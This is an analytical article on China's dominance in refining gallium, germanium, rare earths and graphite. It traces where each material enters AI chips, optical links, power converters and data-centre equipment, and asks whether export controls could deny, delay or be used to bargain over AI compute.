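# Critical-Material Chokepoints in AI Hardware and Control over the Pace of AI

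## The materials, the compute chain and who refines what

AI compute means the chips, memory, networking equipment and data centres used to train and run AI models. Building it requires many metals and minerals, including gallium, germanium, rare earths and graphite. China refines most of the world's supply of each of these four, and since 2023 its government has placed export controls on all of them.

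Can a government that controls a few refined materials also control the pace of AI? AI timelines, the dates by which forecasters expect AI to reach given levels of ability, depend partly on how much compute developers have. A government that could hold back compute could therefore, in principle, change those dates. To do so, it would need a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can stop those who depend on it.

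### From the mine to the data centre

A mining company digs up ore, and a refinery, or processing plant, turns the ore or an intermediate product into material pure enough to use. Component makers turn that material into wafers, magnets, glass fibre or battery electrodes. Equipment makers build these into processors, lasers, power supplies and drives, which an operator installs in a data centre. Different firms usually carry out these steps, often in different countries. In 2022, for example, Western companies mined nearly all of Australia's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but 97 percent of the country's bauxite exports went to China for refining, according to *From Mine to Microchip*, a 2024 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

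Gallium is a metal that chipmakers combine with nitrogen or arsenic to make compound semiconductors, which consist of two or more elements rather than silicon alone. It has no ore of its own, but bauxite contains about 50 parts per million, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) in the yearly commodity summaries of the US Geological Survey (USGS). When a plant dissolves bauxite to make alumina, the powder from which smelters produce aluminium, some of the gallium passes into the liquid. The plant can extract it, for example with a resin that gallium sticks to. Other refiners then purify this low-purity "primary" gallium for use in semiconductors. World primary output was about 848 tonnes in 2024 and an estimated 900 tonnes in 2025, a tiny market compared with those for industrial metals.

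Germanium is a semiconductor used largely in the glass fibre that carries data traffic. Producers get it from certain zinc ores and some deposits of lignite (brown coal). Refining it is expensive because the metal must be more than 99.999 percent pure. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists only six countries known to process or recycle it commercially: the United States, Belgium, Canada, China, Germany and Russia.

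Producers recover gallium and germanium only as byproducts of making other materials. The 50 grams of gallium in a tonne of bauxite would be worth about $29 at the 2025 US import price even if a plant captured all of it, so no company would mine bauxite for the gallium alone. The supply of both metals therefore depends on demand for aluminium and zinc and on how many plants have installed recovery equipment. A higher gallium price does not lead companies to open gallium mines. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts this weak response to price among the reasons such metals carry a high supply risk.

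Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in concentrations worth mining. They are so similar chemically that separating them is the hardest part of production. IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* lists seven stages: extraction, concentration of the ore, chemical upgrading, separation into individual oxides, conversion to metal, alloying, and magnet manufacture. Magnets account for around 95 percent of rare-earth consumption by value. They consist mainly of iron, boron, neodymium and praseodymium, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium to improve performance. Both additives are "heavy" rare earths, which are the scarcest outside China. Companies do open mines specifically for rare earths, but each deposit yields its own mixture, so a producer that wants neodymium must also find buyers for much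 larger amounts of cheap cerium and lanthanum.

Graphite is a form of carbon that producers either mine or synthesise from petroleum coke. It enters data centres mainly in batteries, where it forms the anode, one of the two electrodes. Processing plants must purify mined flake and shape it into tiny spheres before battery makers can use it in anodes.

### How concentrated the refining is

The usual yardstick for concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

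HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, ten equal suppliers score 1,000 and a single supplier scores the maximum of 10,000. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain and found that concentration rises towards the raw materials. The index was about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models, 1,410 for cloud services and 9,804 for gallium.

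The gallium figure can be checked against Schnebele's 2025 estimates of 900,000 kilograms (99.0 percent) from China, 6,000 (0.7 percent) from Russia and 3,000 (0.3 percent) from Japan. China's share contributes about 9,803 to the index, and Russia and Japan together add less than one point. The 2024 figures, with China at 839,000 of 848,000 kilograms, give an index of about 9,790.

For rare earths and graphite, Akimitsu had only China's 2024 shares of processing, which were 90 and 93 percent respectively. The indices of 8,100 and 8,649 are the squares of those shares, so they add no information beyond them. They are also lower bounds, because including other suppliers would raise them slightly.

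Of the four materials, germanium has the least certain production figures. Most producers do not publish their output, so Tolcin gives no world total. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), a survey of China's mineral sector, credits the country with 154 tonnes of refined germanium in 2023, or 77 percent of the world's output. That percentage assumes world output of 200 tonnes, a figure carried over from 2020 because later data were lacking. If world output was 230 tonnes, China's share would be 67 percent. The 2024 CSIS brief gives 68 percent in one passage and about 60 in another. China clearly leads, but nobody outside the industry knows its exact share.

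| Step in the chain | Leading supplier | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, primary production (2025) | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing (2024) | China | 93% | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing (2024) | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| Germanium refining (2023) | China | 77%, on an assumed world total | at least 5,900 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (2025) | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | about 10,000 |
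| Advanced chip packaging (2025) | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory (2025) | one of three firms | about 57% | 4,174 |

Some of these shares have since changed. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, gives the IEA's 2025 figures as 94 percent for battery-grade graphite and 84 percent for the rare earths used in magnets, the latter down from over 90 percent in earlier years. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes the rare-earth decline to new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. But the average share of the top refining country across the energy minerals the IEA tracks rose to a record 70 percent.

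The lower rows of the table matter as much as the upper ones. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into a working AI accelerator. China controls neither chokepoint, so its government would have to weigh any use of its position in gallium or rare earths against what other governments could do with theirs.

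ASML and TSMC are single companies, whereas "China" in the table stands for many producers. USGS counts 16 gallium plants and eight germanium plants there. A national share of 99 percent becomes a chokepoint only if the government can make all those plants act as one supplier. Its tool for doing so is the export licence, which an exporter must obtain for each controlled shipment abroad.

### Reserves are less concentrated than refineries

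High concentration could simply reflect where the ore is, in which case other countries could do little except use less. Akimitsu tested this by calculating the same concentration index for reserves as for mining and refining. Reserves are the part of a mineral deposit that miners can extract profitably at current prices with current technology.

Graphite shows the clearest rise in concentration from reserves to mining to processing. China holds about a third of the world's reserves, 100 million of 310 million tonnes (Stewart 2026, *Graphite (Natural)*), but accounts for 78 percent of mining and 93 percent of processing. The index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Brazil has 74 million tonnes of reserves but mined only 65,000 of the 1.8 million tonnes produced worldwide in 2025. For rare earths, the index rises from 3,394 for reserves to 5,054 for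 mining and 8,100 for processing. Brazil's 21 million tonnes of rare-earth reserves are second only to China's 44 million, but its output is 2,000 tonnes (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths*). Akimitsu found the same order for copper and cobalt and concluded that the chokepoint was "built, not found".

History supports this conclusion at least as strongly as the reserve figures do. China's share of the world's sintered permanent magnet production rose from around half in 2005 to 94 percent in 2024, according to the IEA, although the geology had not changed. Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. According to CSIS's 2025 brief *Beyond Rare Earths*, Chinese authorities encouraged state-owned aluminium companies to install gallium recovery equipment, output surged around 2010, and the price swings that followed drove most foreign producers out of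 the business. Synthetic graphite is made from petroleum coke, so its production isn't tied to any particular ore body, but Akimitsu cites IEA figures that put China's share of the battery-grade product at 91 to 94 percent.

The argument is weaker for some materials than for others. Reserve figures for rare earths add up all the elements by weight, so they do not show where the dysprosium and terbium are. They also change between editions. The USGS survey of China gives the country 40 percent of rare-earth reserves in 2023, while Johnston's newer table implies about 52 percent, because the figure for the rest of the world fell while China's tonnage stayed the same. The test is impossible for germanium because hardly any mine or country reports its germanium reserves.

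Refining capacity is hard to rebuild elsewhere. The IEA estimates that a refinery outside the dominant country costs 20 to more than 150 percent more to build and, on average, about 50 percent more to run. Investors also have to consider that the incumbent could flood the market and undercut them. China's gallium plants, for example, made about 900 tonnes in 2025 but could make 1,600 a year. New mines alone would not solve the problem. BOFIT reports that the IEA expects China's share of natural graphite mining to fall from 80 percent to about 53 percent by 2035, while its share of battery-grade processing stays above 90 percent.

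### What a production share leaves out

USGS puts China's average share of world exports by value in 2020 to 2023 at 68 percent for gallium metal, 58 percent for natural graphite, 41 percent for germanium metal and 26 percent for rare-earth compounds and metals. These shares are well below China's shares of world production because Chinese factories use much of the output themselves. US dependence on China for gallium metal looks smaller still. Between 2021 and 2024, 18 percent of US imports of the metal came from China, compared with 28 percent from Canada and 16 percent from Germany.

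Those trade figures are misleading, however, because neither Canada nor Germany produced any primary gallium in those years. The metal they sold must have come from scrap or from primary gallium made elsewhere, almost always in China. CSIS found the same pattern along the rest of the chain. China's share falls to around 50 percent for high-purity gallium and lower for wafers, but most of the feedstock is still Chinese. Production share is therefore the better guide to dependence for gallium. For germanium, the gap between export and production shares is harder to interpret, since Belgium, Canada and Germany refine or recycle germanium from their own sources as well as from imports.

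More importantly, the index does not measure whether buyers could switch to another material. Akimitsu argues that this does little harm because each market in the study covers a narrow step with few or no ready substitutes, but that assumption needs evidence for each material. The index also does not measure how much of a material AI hardware uses. Gallium scores almost as high as extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Every leading-edge chip needs the lithography machines, but engineering evidence is needed to show whether those chips depend on gallium to a similar degree.

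The cost of the material determines how a chokepoint can hurt. An input's cost share, θ, is the fraction of a product's cost spent on that input. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a small rise in the input's price p raises the product's unit cost C in proportion to θ.

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

When θ is close to zero, even a large price rise hardly changes the final product's cost. In the IEA's example, tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by just 0.1 percent. Gallium is also a negligible part of a chip's cost. Akimitsu infers that the danger is losing the material altogether, since a factory that cannot get gallium at any price cannot make products that require it.

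Gallium's small share of a chipmaker's costs also helps the chipmaker as a buyer. It can pay five or ten times the old price and outbid makers of cheaper goods for whatever supply remains, so a partial cut would fall mainly on other users. To stop AI hardware in particular, a supplier would have to cut deeply enough that even the highest bidders went without, or use licences to block sales to those bidders specifically.

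### Denying, delaying and bargaining

A government with a real chokepoint could try to influence an AI timeline by denying supply, delaying it, or using the threat of either to bargain. Each strategy requires different evidence to judge its chances, and arguments about materials and AI often go wrong by failing to distinguish the three.

The idea of denial comes from a wider literature on economic coercion. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argued that a state with authority over the central points of a global network can exploit a "chokepoint effect" by cutting adversaries off from the network. It can also gather information from what passes through those points. Their two case studies were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send one another payment instructions. The United States was the central power in both. Their 2025 *Foreign Affairs*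 cover story, *The Weaponized World Economy*, described others now using such methods against the United States.

Unlike access to a payment network such as SWIFT, gallium can be stockpiled. A manufacturer can also buy it through a third country, recover it from scrap and, given enough time, get it from a new plant. Denying a rival AI compute by withholding a material would mean closing off all of these routes until AI reaches whatever level of ability is at stake. A market share of 99 percent shows that a supplier could begin such an embargo, but it is poor evidence of how long the embargo would last.

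Delay is a more modest aim. Even if a shortage ends when new plants open, buyers lose the chips they could not make in the meantime. How much time they lose depends on their months of cover (how long their stocks last at a given shortfall between use and incoming supply), how quickly other suppliers or new designs fill the gap, and what else is delaying the data centres. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection. If a data centre has no electricity yet, a six-month shortage of a component may not delay its opening at all.

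A supplier can bargain by threatening to withhold materials without actually doing so. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using one's place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". The strength of a threat depends on how much the target stands to lose, how much the threat would harm the government making it, and whether the target believes it. The target's losses can fall outside AI. The IEA estimates that full use of the rare-earth controls China announced in October 2025 would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. More than $3 trillion of that is in the car industry, while data centres appear only among the additional sectors exposed.

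Leverage that comes mostly from car factories can still affect AI, depending on what the government using it asks for in return. Lower tariffs would leave the AI timeline roughly unchanged. But if the government asks for advanced chips or the machines that make them, its threat to withhold gallium or magnets would add to its own AI compute without reducing its rivals'.

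## Where the four materials enter AI hardware

How much a government could deny, delay or bargain for by withholding a material depends on what AI hardware uses it for. A cut in gallium supplies would be grave if every processor needed the metal, but much less so if only one kind of power converter did. For each use, it matters which physical property the part needs, how much material it takes, and which substitutes would work and at what penalty. These details indicate whether a cut-off would first stop new chips or new data centres, or would stop neither.

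The hardware behind an AI data centre falls into four layers: the accelerators and their memory; the tools and consumables that chipmakers use to produce them; the optical links and power converters; and the disks, cooling, batteries and power supply. Manufacturers seldom publish how much of each material they use, but typical dimensions and densities give estimates accurate to within about a factor of ten.

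| Layer | Material and use | Best replacement | First to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Germanium in transistors | None at equal speed | New chips, though the need is tiny |
| Accelerator | Dysprosium, holmium or yttrium in capacitors | Another rare earth | New servers |
| Tools | Rare-earth magnets in lithography machines | Ferrite magnets | New chip plants |
| Tools | Yttria linings in etching chambers | Alumina | Output of existing chip plants |
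| Tools | Ceria polishing slurry | Silica slurry | Output of existing chip plants |
| Tools | Graphite parts in silicon crystal growth | Carbon-fibre composites, for some parts | Silicon wafers, then chips |
| Links | Gallium arsenide lasers | Indium phosphide lasers | New data centres |
| Links | Germanium in optical fibre | Fluorine-doped fibre | New data centres |
| Power | Gallium nitride converters | Silicon carbide and silicon | Neither |
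| Site | Rare-earth magnets in hard disks | Flash drives | Bulk storage |
| Site | Graphite in backup batteries | Lead-acid batteries | Neither |
| Site | Yttria coatings in gas turbines | Other rare-earth coatings | New on-site power |

### The accelerator and its memory

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. Its logic die, which does the calculations, sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, usually on a thin slice of silicon that connects the two. The die and the memory are also silicon.

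Many accounts nevertheless describe gallium as a processor material. *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025), from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, describes AI processors "containing gallium arsenide semiconductors". An IMF article (2025) lists gallium and germanium as requirements for "advanced circuitry", and USGS's *Key Minerals in Data Centers Infographic* (2025) lists both materials under semiconductors and microchips.

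The CSIS brief on microchip minerals comes closest to naming a mechanism. It lists gallium as a dopant, one of the trace elements that chipmakers add to silicon to change how it conducts. Gallium can do that job, and solar-cell makers use it in their silicon wafers. But the standard dopant for the same purpose in logic chips is boron, which dissolves in silicon at higher concentrations. Gallium also diffuses quickly through silicon dioxide, a common masking layer, so a chipmaker would struggle to keep it in the right place. The brief's list is a loose guide to factory practice, since it also includes iridium, which is not a normal silicon dopant and may be a mistake for indium.

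Suppose a chipmaker used gallium anyway, at the very high concentration of 10²¹ atoms per cubic centimetre, through the top 100 nanometres of a large die of 800 square millimetres. The mass of gallium would be

8 cm² × 10⁻⁵ cm × 10²¹ cm⁻³ × (69.7 g ÷ 6.02 × 10²³) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶ g

or nine micrograms. Even if the process wasted 999 parts in every 1,000, a million processors would need about nine kilograms, against world output of some 900 tonnes a year.

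Statistics on gallium use may have encouraged the confusion. According to USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information*, analog and digital integrated circuits account for 74 percent of US gallium consumption. But about 79 percent of US consumption is in the form of gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and gallium phosphide wafers, and the circuits are mostly radio and radar chips made on those wafers. The 74 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that most integrated circuits contain gallium. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* is worded more carefully, referring to "certain integrated circuits".

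Chipmakers keep their full recipes secret, so outsiders cannot rule out traces of gallium in some processors. Chip laboratories also use beams of gallium ions to cut open finished chips and look for faults, although xenon beams can do much of that work. Neither fact means that every AI processor requires gallium. A cut in gallium supply would affect AI compute through the lasers and power converters around the processor.

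Germanium has a much clearer role in the logic die. Since the early 2000s, leading chipmakers have grown silicon-germanium at the two ends of one type of transistor. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the alloy squeezes the silicon between the two ends and lets charge move faster. To make the newest transistors, which wrap the gate around thin sheets of silicon, manufacturers also grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the alloy to leave the sheets. No other material offers the same combination of fit with silicon and easy removal, and going back to an older transistor design would make chips slower and less energy-efficient.

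However, the amount is tiny. Three alloy layers, each 10 nanometres thick and 30 percent germanium, contain about four milligrams of the metal across a 300-millimetre wafer. A million wafers would need four kilograms, or 400 kilograms if the process used a hundred times what stays on the wafer. China alone produced 154 tonnes in 2023. Germanium is hard to replace in a processor, but chipmakers need so little that recyclers and refiners outside China could supply many times that amount.

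Rare earths are also used near the processor, in the ceramic capacitors that steady its voltage. An AI server contains many thousands of these capacitors. Manufacturers add dysprosium, holmium or yttrium, at roughly one percent of the ceramic, to slow the movement of defects that eventually short-circuit the part. These additives probably total a few grams per server at most. One of these elements can often replace another, but without any of them, capacitors would have to be larger or would fail sooner. Losing the supply of all three would delay new servers even if their chips were ready.

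### The tools and consumables that make chips

Chip plants use rare earths and graphite that do not end up in the finished product. Some of the material is built into machines that last for decades, and some is consumed as it wears away or is washed out as waste. A shortage of material for new machines limits expansion, while a shortage of consumables can cut output at existing plants.

Permanent magnets belong to the long-lived machinery. In a lithography machine, the wafer stage carries the wafer beneath the light and must accelerate, stop and reverse for every exposure, with errors of a few nanometres at most. Coils drive the stage by pushing against plates of magnets. The force F on a coil is

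F = B × I × L

where B is the magnetic field, I the current and L the length of wire in the field. Neodymium magnets produce about three times the field of ferrite, the usual magnet without rare earths. With ferrite, a designer would need three times the current for the same force, and the coils would give off nine times the heat. The result would be a slower machine and years of redesign.

According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, dysprosium helps the magnets in lithography machines and ion implanters, which fire dopants into silicon, resist demagnetisation at high temperature. Some chipmaking equipment uses samarium-cobalt magnets, which tolerate heat better, but samarium is also a rare earth. In October 2025, China announced rare-earth rules that included a clause on advanced chipmaking. The newsletter then cited a report that ASML was lobbying Dutch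 and US officials for alternatives.

ASML builds only a few dozen extreme-ultraviolet machines a year. Even if each used a tonne of magnets, together they would take well under 0.1% of world magnet output. Existing machines keep their magnets, so a cut-off in magnet supply would first delay deliveries of new machines, then delay the plants waiting for them, and only later affect the supply of chips.

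Yttrium matters sooner. Chipmakers etch patterns with a fluorine plasma, which turns silicon into a gas that pumps can remove. The plasma also attacks the walls of the etching chamber, which are commonly lined with yttrium oxide (yttria) or yttrium fluoride, according to Geopolitechs. These linings protect the walls because yttrium and fluorine form a solid that stays on the surface. Alumina is the nearest replacement, but it wears faster and sheds more particles, and a single particle can ruin a chip. A plant that switched to alumina would stop more often for maintenance and discard more chips.

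A coating 150 micrometres thick over a square metre of parts weighs about 750 grams, so a plant with a thousand chambers, each containing a square metre of coated parts, would hold less than a tonne of coating. But plants must replace or recoat the parts regularly. In their 2026 ranking, IEA analysts place yttrium among the materials with the highest risk exposure, together with gallium, germanium, graphite and the magnet rare earths. In October 2026, *Japan is Just "Months" Away From Running Out* (Bleeker, 2026) reported that Japan had only months of yttrium left and that the United States had no commercial plant to fill the gap. It is an article for investors, so it is weak evidence about any particular firm's supply. Japanese companies make many of the world's ceramic chamber parts, so a Japanese shortage could affect chip plants in other countries.

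Cerium poses a smaller problem, although chip plants use it up even faster. Between manufacturing steps, a plant polishes each wafer flat with a slurry of fine particles. Cerium oxide, or ceria, bonds briefly with the silicon dioxide on the surface and pulls it away, but hardly touches the silicon nitride beneath. The plant can therefore stop polishing at the nitride, which matters most when it levels the insulation between transistors. Silica slurry can also polish oxide but is less selective, so thickness is less even and more chips are rejected. Each polishing step uses perhaps two grams of ceria per wafer, or about two tonnes for a million wafers. A government could interrupt the supply of suitably fine, pure particles, but refiners elsewhere could still get cerium, which is cheap and plentiful.

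Graphite enters AI hardware production at the start, when wafer makers pull a single crystal from silicon melted at 1,414°C in a quartz crucible. Quartz softens at that temperature, so a graphite holder supports the crucible, and graphite heaters supply the heat. Graphite conducts electricity, stays strong when very hot and can be extremely pure. Carbon-fibre composites can replace it in some parts. Metals such as molybdenum also survive the heat but may contaminate the silicon. One crystal-growing furnace contains several hundred kilograms of graphite, which wears and needs regular replacement.

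Crystal-growing furnaces use dense, fine-grained synthetic graphite, which is a different product from the graphite in batteries. Companies in Japan, Germany and France make it, as do Chinese companies, so China has less control over crystal growth than over battery-grade graphite, where it does more than 90 percent of the processing. If supplies of furnace graphite stopped entirely, wafer production would fall as furnace parts wore out, and chip production would fall once plants had used up their wafers.

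### Optical links and power conversion

A large model runs across thousands of accelerators, which must exchange data constantly. Copper cables can connect accelerators in the same rack, but at current speeds they carry a signal only a metre or two. Longer connections use transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back.

Silicon is a poor light source because its electrons usually release heat when they fall to a lower energy level. Gallium arsenide and indium phosphide emit light efficiently. Optical links of up to about 100 metres typically use gallium arsenide lasers at a wavelength of 850 nanometres, and longer ones use indium phosphide lasers at 1,310 nanometres or more. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a US think tank, counts the indium phosphide in transceivers among the small components with strategic importance.

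A gallium arsenide laser chip a quarter of a millimetre on each side and 150 micrometres thick contains about 24 micrograms of gallium, so a module with eight of them contains about 0.2 milligrams. A million modules would need 200 grams, or two kilograms if manufacturing wasted nine-tenths of the metal. Network designers can switch to indium phosphide lasers at a higher price, but the thin light-emitting layers of those lasers usually contain some gallium too. Silicon photonics, which puts the rest of the optical circuit on a silicon chip, still needs a laser made of one of these materials. A complete loss of gallium would therefore stop production of new optical links. Chip plants could keep making accelerators, but operators could not connect them into large new clusters.

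At the receiving end, a photodetector turns the light back into current. A semiconductor absorbs light only up to a wavelength λ that depends on its energy gap E:

λ (nanometres) ≈ 1,240 ÷ E (electronvolts)

Silicon's band gap of 1.12 electronvolts means it absorbs light only up to about 1,100 nanometres, so it is transparent to the wavelengths used in longer optical links. Germanium's direct band gap of 0.8 electronvolts extends the range to 1,550 nanometres, and chipmakers can grow germanium directly on silicon. The main alternative, indium gallium arsenide, works very well but usually requires a separate chip and extra assembly. It also replaces a dependence on germanium with one on gallium and indium.

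Much more germanium goes into the fibre. Manufacturers add germanium dioxide to the core to raise its refractive index slightly above that of the surrounding glass, which keeps light in the core. Tolcin ranks fibre optics first among US uses of germanium, and CSIS puts fibre at one-third of germanium demand. If the world produces about 200 tonnes of germanium and some 500 million kilometres of new fibre a year, each kilometre uses roughly 0.13 grams. A campus with a million kilometres of fibre would use about 130 kilograms.

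Single-mode fibre, the type used over longer distances, can be made without germanium. Manufacturers already sell a version with a core of pure silica and an outer glass doped with fluorine to lower its refractive index. It loses less light than ordinary fibre, which is why undersea cables use it. The IEA's description of germanium as hard to replace in high-performance fibre is therefore too strong for single-mode fibre, as is CSIS's view that there is no alternative without significant performance losses. However, pure-silica fibre is slower and more expensive to make, and factories could not convert all their output quickly. Hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air, needs little or no germanium but remains scarce and expensive. A germanium cut-off would probably raise the price of fibre and delay some new networks, with data-centre operators better able to pay than most telephone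 companies.

Gallium is increasingly used in power conversion. AI racks today typically distribute electricity at about 54 volts. A one-megawatt rack would draw about 18,500 amperes at that voltage but only 1,250 at 800 volts. Heat loss in a given conductor rises with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts that loss by a factor of about 220. Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, has announced a move to 800-volt distribution.

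The converters that step 800 volts down to the roughly one volt a processor needs must switch very quickly. Gallium nitride withstands about ten times the electric field that silicon does, so a switch made from it can be thinner, with less resistance and stored charge, and the components around it can be smaller. Silicon carbide works well at the high-voltage end and ordinary silicon at the low-voltage end, and factories make both in volume. Replacing gallium nitride with them would mean bulkier converters and somewhat more waste heat. In a 100-megawatt data centre, each percentage point of lost efficiency means another megawatt of heat. The lost efficiency would reduce the compute an operator could run on a fixed power supply, but it would not prevent the data centre from opening. Silicon carbide would also bring a smaller dependence on graphite, because its crystals grow in graphite crucibles.

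A gallium nitride converter chip contains little gallium. A gallium arsenide wafer 150 millimetres across is made entirely of the compound and holds about 31 grams of gallium, whereas most gallium nitride power chips have only a thin film on a silicon wafer. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites the German chipmaker Infineon's September 2024 announcement of the first such technology on 300-millimetre wafers. A film five micrometres thick on a wafer of that size holds about 1.8 grams of gallium. Even at a generous five square centimetres of chip per kilowatt, the converters in a gigawatt of data centres would contain about 13 kilograms. Manufacturing them might consume ten times that.

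### Disks, cooling, batteries and power supply

Hard disks are the most familiar use of rare earths in a data centre. One magnet assembly swings the arm that reads the disk, and another spins the platters. A large drive contains on the order of ten grams of neodymium magnets, which are about 30 percent rare earth by weight. Ferrite magnets would make the arm too slow or too heavy. Flash drives have no magnets and run faster, but cost several times as much per terabyte. Operators already use flash to feed data to accelerators, so a magnet shortage would mainly affect bulk storage.

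Rare earths recovered from old hard drives can partly replace new supply. Microsoft has begun recovering them from its data-centre drives, according to Trellis' *Microsoft is mining hard drives for rare earths* (2025). In Magnetics Magazine's *Capturing Rare Earth Material from Hard Disk Drives*, Tom Lograsso of the Critical Materials Innovation Hub, a US government research programme, says a recycling team took an acid-free recovery process from the laboratory to demonstration scale in eight years.

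Cooling fans and pumps also contain rare-earth magnets, which make their motors small and efficient. Ferrite motors can replace most of these motors, but they are larger and heavier and use more electricity. Larger chillers can use induction motors, which have no permanent magnets. A shortage would force equipment makers to redesign and retest products, which could delay some sites by months, but the replacement motors are ordinary industrial goods.

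FP Analytics notes that data centres use lithium-ion batteries for backup and, increasingly, to smooth fluctuations in their electricity supply. Each kilowatt-hour of battery needs about one kilogram of graphite, which holds lithium between its layers and releases it again with little damage. Five minutes of backup for a 100-megawatt site takes about 8.3 megawatt-hours of batteries, which contain about eight tonnes of graphite. Four hours of storage would need 400 tonnes. Lead-acid batteries are an established replacement for short backup, though they take more floor space and wear out sooner. A graphite cut-off would hurt car makers far more than data centres, except where an operator planned to use large batteries in place of a grid connection.

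Data centres that generate their own electricity with gas turbines also depend on yttrium. Mines Newsroom, the Colorado School of Mines' news service, describes an article by Morgan Bazilian, director of the school's Payne Institute, on the yttrium that helps cool the turbines behind many data centres. The hottest blades are insulated with a ceramic coating of zirconia containing about 7 or 8 percent yttria by weight. The yttria keeps the zirconia from cracking as it heats and cools. Some alternative coatings use gadolinium, another rare earth. A turbine run cooler because it had less protection would lose output and efficiency. New turbines and overhauls need the coating, so a lasting shortage could delay power to a finished data centre.

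### What bills of materials add

A bill of materials lists the materials in a product and the amount of each. Bills of materials for data centres consistently show that most of the mass is outside the computers. The World Economic Forum (2025) estimates 60 to 75 tonnes of minerals for every megawatt, mainly in power and cooling systems. FPRI estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre needs 2,700 tons of copper, 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel.

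Estimates of copper use per megawatt depend heavily on what the analyst counts. According to the World Economic Forum, Microsoft's 80-megawatt site in Chicago used about 26 tonnes per megawatt including on-site and nearby power connections, but roughly 12 tonnes for the facility alone. FPRI's estimate of 27 tons per megawatt is close to the wider count.

*Mineral demand from AI data centers* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a Payne Institute study, has the most detailed model, covering 20 materials from 2025 to 2035. According to Metal Radar's *Theme of the Day*, the study assigns each material to physical components and estimates kilograms per megawatt, or per megawatt-hour for batteries. It then applies those figures separately to new training sites, new inference sites (which run finished models for users) and data centres that existed before 2025. The model also allows battery chemistry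 and storage technology to change over time. Copper makes up 82 to 83 percent of the total mass, and 64 percent of the copper goes into grid transmission and distribution, so more than half of the modelled mass is copper in the grid.

Amoah and colleagues also found that supply risk comes more from processing particular mineral forms than from raw tonnage. In a July 2026 follow-up, *AI’s Hidden Mineral Crisis*, they argued that the main constraints are power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity, rather than AI chips.

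Much of the rare-earth total is in storage, so rare earths do not follow copper's pattern. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, estimates that the rare-earth content of a standard server varies about sevenfold, depending on the number of hard disks. It also notes that data on AI-specific data centres are scarce. An accelerator server with flash storage may contain far less rare earth than an ordinary storage server, so a figure for the average data centre is a poor guide to an AI data centre.

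Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* reaches the most reassuring conclusion, that shortages of critical minerals would not hinder new data centres. Lux assumed that world data-centre capacity would double to 240 gigawatts by 2030 and based its estimates on a 100-megawatt reference site, counting only the IT hardware. Demand for nearly all the materials came to 10 percent or less of annual world production. Lux expects community opposition and slow grid connections to cause more delay than mineral shortages.

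That is good evidence that geology and total output will not limit data-centre growth, but it does not answer the question of a cut-off. If one country withholds its output, the relevant comparison is with what everyone else produces. Let d be data-centre demand as a share of world supply and s the dominant country's share of that supply. Data centres would then need a fraction

r = d ÷ (1 − s)

of the remaining output. IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data-centre demand for gallium in 2030 could equal up to 10 percent of current supply. With 99 percent of primary production in China, r is 10, meaning that data centres alone would need ten times the output of all other countries. For rare earths, FP Analytics cites an IEA estimate that data centres could add about 3 percent to world demand by 2030. With 90 percent of processing in China, r is 0.3. The same "small" demand thus leads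 to opposite conclusions for the two materials, and the rare-earth figure would be worse for dysprosium and terbium alone.

The gallium result depends on the IEA's upper estimate of ten percent of 2024 output, or about 85 tonnes, which looks high. At 130 kilograms per gigawatt, including manufacturing losses, that would supply the power converters for some 650 gigawatts of data centres in a single year, whereas the World Economic Forum expects total capacity to exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA must be counting other uses, or assuming much more gallium per converter. If actual demand were a hundredth of the IEA's upper estimate, Russia and Japan's combined output of nine tonnes would cover it about ten times over. Whether a complete embargo would leave data centres short depends on how much gallium AI hardware uses, and the published estimates do not settle that.

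Bills of materials also omit what chip plants consume during production, such as yttria linings, ceria slurry and furnace graphite, because these do not remain in the accelerator. Yet these are the uses through which a cut-off could reduce the output of plants already in operation. Mass does not indicate importance either. A site that lacks a hundred tonnes of structural steel can buy it elsewhere, but without a few kilograms of laser material it may have no network.

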